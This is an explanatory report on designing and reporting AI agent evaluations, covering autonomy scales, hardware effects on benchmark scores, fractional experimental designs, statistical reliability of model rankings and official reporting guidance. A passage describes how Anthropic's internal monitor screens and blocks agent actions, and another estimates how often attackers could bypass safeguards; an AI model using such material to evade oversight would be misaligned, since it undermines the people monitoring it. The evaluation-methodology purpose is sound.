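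Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A constant tendency to overcredit AI would raise the figures but probably wouldn't create such a steep increase. Changes in the records, such as staff documenting their agents' work more fully, could affect the trend more.

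The index also doesn't give a success rate at each level. It measures how much work people hand over, so the increase could come from better models, greater trust in them or a different mix of tasks.

METR has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This agrees with the absence of any work at AL5.

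Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling of pace doesn't confirm the 26% either. If that figure were a share of working time, and the work Claude led now took no time while everything else stayed the same, development would be only about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). Most of a doubling would have to come from other sources, such as AI's help with work that people still direct.

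People may supervise AL4 work as a whole, but they don't approve most of the individual actions within it. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

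Customer data are broader but less detailed. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found that people used Claude as an aid in just over half of the conversations on its chat service, while businesses that built Claude into their own software mostly handed tasks over to it. The success rate fell as tasks got longer. The chat and business groups differ in their users and tasks as well as in human involvement, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of autonomy.

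Each scale defines its levels differently, so a report that gives an autonomy level also needs to name the scale. The table compares levels 3 and 4 on five scales.

| Scale | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Agent does the work and consults the user | Agent asks only when blocked or before consequential actions |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | System can do most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | System can do all tasks in certain circumstances |
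| Zheng and colleagues, permission | Person supervises, and actions need approval or a way to undo or limit their effects | Person sets goals and limits but doesn't approve individual actions |
| Morris and colleagues | Human and AI collaborate as equals | AI drives the work, and a human guides it or does some subtasks |
| Epoch AI's scale, as Anthropic uses it | AI does large parts of a task under close direction | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, under supervision |

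Zheng and colleagues classify ExxonMobil's drilling-data system as A3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it would probably be level 4 because a person approves its consequential actions. An average across studies that used different scales would have no clear meaning.

### The same agent with more memory

An autonomy rating applies only to the setup that was tested. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state an agent's highest permitted autonomy level. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows that changing the computer alone can also affect a benchmark score.

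Anthropic's engineers noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Each task runs in a container, an isolated workspace on a shared computer. One setting determines the resources guaranteed to the container, and another sets the limit at which the computer shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief jump in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let tasks temporarily exceed that amount.

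The engineers then tested six resource settings, from this strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strict limit, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strict one.

Fewer crashes explain only part of this gain. Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the change in success was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the runs that crashed would apparently have failed anyway. When the limit was then removed entirely, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that rise must have had another cause.

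According to Anthropic, extra resources allow approaches that don't work on a smaller machine. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing many standard data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only the programming language's standard library, which needs much less memory. The hardware can therefore change models' rankings as well as their scores.

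The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no significance test, so chance may account for some of the difference. The hardware effect had the same direction for several Anthropic models but varied in size, and the company hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models.

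Anthropic recommends that evaluators state both the guaranteed resources and the resource limit, and set them far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes without making the tasks easier. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount did this. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until they know the setups match. This is sensible for this kind of test, but 3 points is not a general margin of error, since the gap between the extreme settings was twice as large.

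Whether to count infrastructure errors as failures depends on how someone will use the score. A researcher comparing models can reasonably exclude crashes caused by the test's computers. A firm that plans to run the agent under the same strict memory limit should count them, because its runs will crash too. A firm whose machines have much more memory should expect a score closer to the one measured without a limit.

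### Safeguards as a test condition

Anthropic has released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. A table that lists them as two models could make a difference in safeguards look like a difference in capability. Testing both in the same harness, with the same tools and budget, would give a fairly direct estimate of how much the safeguards change the score. The change is likely to be largest in areas the safeguards target and may be close to zero elsewhere.

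We can't work out a model's exact score with safeguards from its score without them, even if we know how often the safeguards block a task. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of tasks without safeguards, and a filter blocks 15% of the tasks. The score falls to 65% if the filter blocks only tasks the model would have solved, stays at 80% if it blocks only tasks the model would have failed, and falls to 68% (0.80 × 0.85) if the blocks are unrelated to success. An evaluator can find the actual figure only by running the tasks with the filter on.

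The rate of blocking in ordinary work is also a poor guide to specialised work. At the rate in Anthropic's August data, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions would have about a 2% chance of being blocked at least once, assuming that blocks are independent, which suggests that the monitor would rarely affect a typical task on that platform. The rate could be much higher for security research, where legitimate work can look like an attack, so someone buying an agent for that work would need results from similar tasks.

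A score from a test of dangerous capabilities with safeguards off is relevant to what people with authorised access to the unrestricted model could do, and to what attackers could do if they removed or bypassed the safeguards. It overstates what an ordinary user of the protected product could do.

To estimate the risk of misuse, an evaluator has to combine a capability score measured without safeguards with a test of the safeguards. Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 30% of attempts without safeguards, and an attacker gets past the safeguards in 2% of attempts. If the two are independent, the chance of success is 0.6% per attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 45%. If the attacker finds a bypass that works every time, the chance of success is 30% per attempt from then on. A report on the system with safeguards should therefore state how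 many attempts the testers made and whether a successful bypass worked again.

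## How can a report show several variables at once?

The obvious way is to test every combination of settings and report all the results. Six models, three tool settings and three autonomy levels make 54 combinations, or cells. Testing each cell on 100 tasks would take 5,400 runs, which would cost about $7,000 at $1.29 per task, the average Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified.

The individual cells would still be imprecise. For a system that solves half of its tasks, the 95% margin of error is

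1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percentage points either way. The margin on the difference between two such cells is about 14 points if they use different tasks. Halving these margins takes four times as many tasks, and testing each combination in four harnesses would multiply the cost by four again.

Averages over many cells are more precise than results for single cells, because each run counts towards the averages for its model, its tool setting and its autonomy level. Each tool setting covers 18 cells and 1,800 runs. But if every cell uses the same 100 tasks, the extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty about how the systems would do on other tasks.

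### Running fewer cells

The simplest way to reduce the number of cells is to vary fewer variables. An evaluator who wants to know whether tools help all six models equally could have each model work without human help in each tool setting. That takes 18 cells instead of 54, but the results apply only to unassisted work.

The evaluator also has to record the variables that stay fixed. *HEPTABench* (2026), which describes a framework for testing agents on particle physics, separates the model, the harness, the tools and the provider, which is the service the evaluator uses to reach the model. The provider matters because two services can advertise the same model but handle its context or sampling differently.

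*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) separates the variables that define the test conditions from those under study. Its two agents, two tasks and two metrics make eight groups. Within each group, 18 runs vary reasoning effort and two other settings, so readers can see the effect of effort in each group. Each group has only six runs per effort level, and no configuration was repeated to show how much its score varies by chance.

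Existing results can sometimes replace new runs. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses 64,380 run records from the SWE-bench leaderboard, which covers 43 harnesses but lacks most combinations of harness and model. The paper holds the harness constant by comparing 33 models in mini-SWE-agent, and holds the model constant by comparing results for three models that each appear in six to eight harnesses. The second comparison is weaker evidence because different teams submitted the entries, which may differ in more than their harness.

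An evaluator can also keep all the variables and run only a balanced selection of cells, called a fractional design. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review of the mathematics behind these designs, gives an example in which seven two-setting variables have 128 combinations but the design needs only 16 runs. The table below shows how to cut the 54 cells to 18.

| | No human help | Approvals only | Collaboration |
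|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Models 1 and 4 | Models 2 and 5 | Models 3 and 6 |
| Terminal | Models 3 and 6 | Models 1 and 4 | Models 2 and 5 |
| Terminal and browser | Models 2 and 5 | Models 3 and 6 | Models 1 and 4 |

Every model appears once in each row and once in each column, so no model gets more tools or more help than another. But an interaction can look like a difference between models. If a browser helps only when a person works alongside the agent, only models 1 and 4 will benefit, and they will look better than they are.

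*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a fractional design to test four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground processes. The additions were a documentation search, a validator that the agent could call, a completion check that sent invalid files back for repair, and a page of notes from earlier tasks (memory). Including or omitting each addition gives 16 possible combinations. The experiment included the eight with an even number of additions: none, each possible pair, and all four.

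Each score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the files matched a correct set. The four cells with search scored 0.885, 0.857, 0.893 and 0.885, an average of 0.880. The four without it scored 0.910, 0.919, 0.921 and 0.917, an average of 0.917. Search lowered the average score by 0.037. The same eight cells also give the effects of the other three additions.

They can't show which additions interact, though. In four of the cells, search and the completion check are both on or both off, and the same is true of the validator and memory in exactly those four cells. Those cells average 0.010 lower than the others. An interaction within either pair could explain the difference, or it could be chance.

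Running more cells removes some of this ambiguity. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a paper on how developers train models, uses 16 of the 32 combinations of five switches. That is enough to separate the effect of each switch from the interaction between each pair, if interactions among three or more switches are small.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model. The systems had eight stages with two to five options each, giving 30,720 combinations. They estimated that running them all would cost more than $600,000 in model fees alone. An algorithm picked 242 informative combinations, and they ran 167 of them. They dropped 63 after a separate test found that one slow option made no measurable difference, and 12 more failed because of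 time limits. The whole study, including further experiments, cost about $5,200.

Estimating all 28 pairwise interactions between the stages would have required 232 parameters, too many for 167 runs, so Levy and colleagues tested some combinations directly. The three techniques that most improved the search results would have raised quality by 47% if their separate gains had added up, but a system that combined them gained only 17%. An evaluator can use a fractional design to find promising settings, but should then run the exact combination that the report recommends.

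### Giving every system the same tasks

Using the same tasks in every cell makes comparisons more precise at no extra cost. Suppose one system solves 53 of 100 tasks and another solves 47. If they attempted different tasks, the margin on the 6-point lead is about 14 points. If they attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can count disagreements. With 13 tasks that only the first system solved and 7 that only the second solved, the margin is

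1.96 × √(20 − 6²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 points. Getting the same precision with separate tasks would take about two and a half times as many. The lead could still be chance, and pairing doesn't make either system's own score more precise.

### What a statistical model adds to an average

NIST AI 800-3 is a report from the US standards institute on statistical models for benchmark results. It separates two meanings of accuracy, according to NIST's summary, *New Report* (2026). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the test, and *generalised accuracy* is performance on the larger population of similar questions.

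If a model always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is 50%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is also about 50%, but with a margin of error of 10 points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Evaluators who publish one average often don't say which they mean.

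NIST demonstrates an approach based on generalised linear mixed models. A simple version is

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty.

The equation treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a common distribution, so each model's results help estimate how hard the questions are for all the others. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It can also separate the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question.

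A plain average doesn't show how much results vary between questions or between repeats of the same question. NIST fitted statistical models of this kind to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about small data tables and one about logical fallacies, a set of the language models averaged roughly 83%. Their results varied less between repeats of the same question on the table task than on the fallacy task, but more from one question to another. An evaluator with money for more runs would therefore gain more from new questions on the table task than on the fallacy task, where repeats are more useful.

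Mixed models usually give narrower margins for generalised accuracy than an average does, but they need more assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed. If the assumptions are wrong, the margins may be too narrow. NIST says evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

An evaluator could extend the equation with terms for tools, autonomy and their interactions. For the 54 cells, a version without interactions needs ten numbers besides the task difficulties: an overall level, five differences between models, two between tool settings and two between autonomy levels. Adding every pairwise interaction raises the total to 34.

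A mixed model can also move each noisy cell part of the way towards the score that the rest of the grid predicts, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose the grid predicts 50% for a cell that scored 60%, with a standard error of 5 points. If interactions typically shift cells by about 5 points as well, the pooled estimate is roughly

50 + 5² / (5² + 5²) × (60 − 50) = 55%.

With 400 tasks in the cell, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the estimate would be 58%. Pooling can hide a real exception, such as a model that performs poorly in only one harness, so the report should also include the raw scores.

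### Why more tasks may not settle a model ranking

Evaluators can also use a fitted model to decide where more runs would help most. Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests, does this by dividing the variation in scores into *variance components*, one for each source.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 29,923 runs from Princeton's HAL leaderboard. The runs covered 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks, with each reasoning-effort setting counted as a separate model. The table gives some of the components as standard deviations in log-odds.

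| Source of variation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Harness | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
| Model × task | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Model × benchmark | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Model × harness | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |
| Model × benchmark × harness | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 |

Scores vary far more between tasks than between models, but this doesn't affect a ranking if every model attempts the same tasks, because a hard task is hard for all of them. A harness that lowers every model's score equally doesn't affect the ranking either. Only interactions with the model, where a task or harness affects some models more than others, can change the order.

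The reliability of a model ranking is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

reliability = M / (M + MB/*b* + MH/*h* + MBH/(*b* × *h*) + MT/*t* + R/(*t* × *h*)).

M is the variance between models. MB, MH and MT are the variances of the model's interactions with benchmark, harness and task, and MBH is the variance of the interaction among model, benchmark and harness. R is the remaining variation, which is about 3.29 in this kind of equation. The evaluator chooses the number of benchmarks (*b*), the number of harnesses (*h*) and the total number of tasks (*t*).

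Adding tasks shrinks only the last two terms. With one benchmark and one harness, reliability can't exceed M / (M + MB + MH + MBH), however large *t* gets. Squaring the estimates in the table gives 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or about 0.46. The same formula gives the reliability an evaluator could get from about 200 runs per model.

| How to spend about 200 runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|
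| 200 tasks from one benchmark, one harness | 0.46 |
| 100 tasks from one benchmark, two harnesses | 0.54 |
| 198 tasks from nine benchmarks, one harness | 0.74 |
| 99 tasks from nine benchmarks, two harnesses | 0.82 |

With 200 tasks, the first design has already reached its limit to two decimal places. Hardy and colleagues' own projections, which propagate the uncertainty in each component, are similar, at about 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for nine with the same total number of tasks. These figures apply to claims about agent work in general, so someone interested only in software repair has no reason to add web-browsing tasks.

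Within single benchmarks, the reliability of the model ranking ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Unlimited further tasks would raise it by at most 0.097, and on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, only from 0.148 to 0.153. But rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. The two results are compatible because a harness that suits one model is part of that system's performance, but a source of error when ranking the models alone.

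HAL's uneven coverage makes the harness estimates much less certain. Each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on a single benchmark. On USACO, a set of programming competition problems, 13 models and two harnesses form only 14 model-harness pairs, so only one model ran in both harnesses. With so little overlap, the analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of a good harness from that of an easy benchmark or a well-matched model. The interval for the harness component runs from almost nothing to more than twice the model component. Hardy and colleagues also measured how closely two harnesses agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is complete agreement. The estimate for Online Mind2Web was 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

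The estimates therefore support testing models in more harnesses, but they don't show how much that would help on any one benchmark. Reliability is also lower when the ranked models are close in ability, even on the same test.

Spreading runs more widely can also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000, while Hardy and colleagues project that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

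### Controlled comparisons and strongest performance

An evaluator has to decide what claim a table will support before choosing which cells to print. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI distinguishes a controlled comparison from a claim about capability under strong elicitation. A controlled comparison uses the same tasks, scoring and budget for every system, and the same harness or small set of harnesses chosen in advance. The second kind of claim concerns a system's strongest credible performance, so the evaluator uses the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose for that system.

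OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier context as the run grew longer. Results from a shared harness without that feature would therefore understate what the model can do.

OpenAI has an interest in these choices, because it develops both the models under test and Codex, the harness it recommends. It asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, which is reasonable because many customers use the models that way. It also offers the open-source Codex CLI as an example of a shared harness for comparing companies' systems. Using Codex CLI for these comparisons could favour models that OpenAI trained to work in it. The *Harness-Bench* results don't show a consistent advantage of this kind, but an evaluator can reduce the risk by using several harnesses.

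In a controlled comparison, the shared settings can go in a heading, which leaves a short table. The scores below are invented.

*Same 100 tasks, shared harness with a terminal, limit of 10 million tokens, no human help*

| Model | Tasks solved | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2.1 million |
| B | 55 | 1.4 million |

For strongest performance, the settings differ between rows and need their own columns.

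*Same 100 tasks, each system tuned separately, no human help*

| Model | Harness | Token limit | Setups tried | Tasks solved | Still improving at the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer's own | 50 million | 3 | 70 | No |
| B | Custom, condenses context | 100 million | 12 | 78 | Yes |

The first table supports the claim that A did better than B under those conditions, subject to the margin of error. The second table supports a separate claim about each system, and B's score is only a lower bound. It doesn't show that B is the better model, because B had a larger budget and more tuning. OpenAI recommends labelling any comparison between separately tuned setups as a comparison of systems.

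### What official guidance asks evaluators to record

Evaluators can draw on several published lists of what to report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to produce *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed and colleagues used it to check developers' reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives broader guidance and comes from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests of language models. Ten governments' testing bodies published it in July 2026.

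The table compares them, using STREAM's summary checklist. A dash means that the document has no specific item on the subject.

| Subject | STREAM | Canadian guidance | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version | Version and settings | Version and provider |
| Harness and tools | Part of elicitation | Part of system settings | Agent tests out of scope |
| Test-time budget | Number of runs | One attempt or many | Reasoning effort, trials per question |
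| Autonomy level | – | – | – |
| Safeguards | Those active in the test | – | On or off, with reasons |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Confidence intervals | Standard errors or intervals |
| Other conditions tried | Results under alternative conditions | – | Settings tried and discarded |
| Evaluator's interests | – | Conflicts of interest | – |

STREAM's request for results under alternative conditions is the most useful for a table with several variables, because it covers scores as well as settings. For agents, OpenAI's list is more specific than any of these three and includes the harness, tool access, turns, tokens, retries, time and cost. Like the other three, it has no separate item for human help, so an evaluator who follows all four could still leave out the autonomy level.

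The Network's document leaves agent tests out of scope, which is a large gap. The Network says that many of its practices still apply to these tests and refers readers elsewhere for harness design and agent reliability. Its advice on comparability does carry over. It recommends that evaluators always score outputs the same way, but vary how they generate them when the aim is to find a model's best performance.

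The Network also warns evaluators not to tune a system on the questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score, though it says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Holding questions back protects against an inflated score but increases the margin of error. If an evaluator keeps 25 of 100 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of about 20 points.

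The table should include margins of error. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87% isn't good evidence that it is better.

### One variable in EU law, and several in its annex

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would fall just below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with 120 billion parameters and the same number of tokens would be just above it, at 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using a single variable is practical because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model, but it would separate these two models even though they might perform almost identically.

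Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for judging a model, including its parameter count, its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. Unlike parameter count, autonomy and tool access depend on how the model is set up, so an assessment that uses them has to name the system the evaluator tested.

According to the Network's document, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements affect elicitation. A low score from a basic harness has little external validity for a product with better tools, and nobody can reproduce a score from tuned elicitation without the harness, prompts and budget used to get it.

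### A results table from published figures

Ho and colleagues published enough detail about their GEOS experiment to fill in a table of this kind. The heading shows what they held fixed, the first column shows what they varied, and "not run" marks combinations they didn't test. Figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code; detailed written instructions, no human help; limit of 1,500 seconds; three runs per cell; missing or invalid files score 0*

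| Additions to the harness | 17 easier tasks | 10 harder tasks | Change on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 ± 0.024 | 0.720 ± 0.081 | – |
| Search and memory | 0.885 ± 0.014 | Not run | – |
| Validator and memory | 0.921 ± 0.007 | 0.768 ± 0.005 | +0.048 |
| Completion check and validator | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.781 ± 0.002 | +0.061 |
| Completion check, validator and memory | 0.911 ± 0.018 | 0.783 ± 0.022 | +0.063 |
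| All four | 0.885 ± 0.008 | Not run | – |

An average over all 27 tasks would hide the main pattern. Without search, the additions changed the score by at most 0.011 on the easier tasks but raised it by about 0.05 to 0.06 on the harder ones.

The gains on the harder tasks are less certain than the small standard deviations suggest. With only three runs, the baseline's 95% confidence interval is about ±0.20, so all of these gains could be due to chance. Ho and colleagues trace most of the baseline's variation to one run in which the agent produced an unreadable file. They also tested a version of the agent that had revised its own notes and instructions, which gained an average of 0.069 on the harder tasks. Two of the ten tasks improved by 0.406 and 0.284, which accounts for the whole average gain, so the other eight made no net difference. A supplementary table of scores by task would show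 this.

Similarly, an autonomy column should give both the help available to the agent and how often the agent used it. In a separate experiment with less detailed instructions, Ho and colleagues let the agent consult a supervisor, played by another AI model with the full instructions. The agent did so in one of 32 runs, and again in one of 32 when they reworded the prompt. Instead, it mostly copied missing values from example files. Scores were within one percentage point of those without a supervisor. If a table labelled these runs "assisted", readers would probably conclude that help made no difference, even though the agent had hardly used any.
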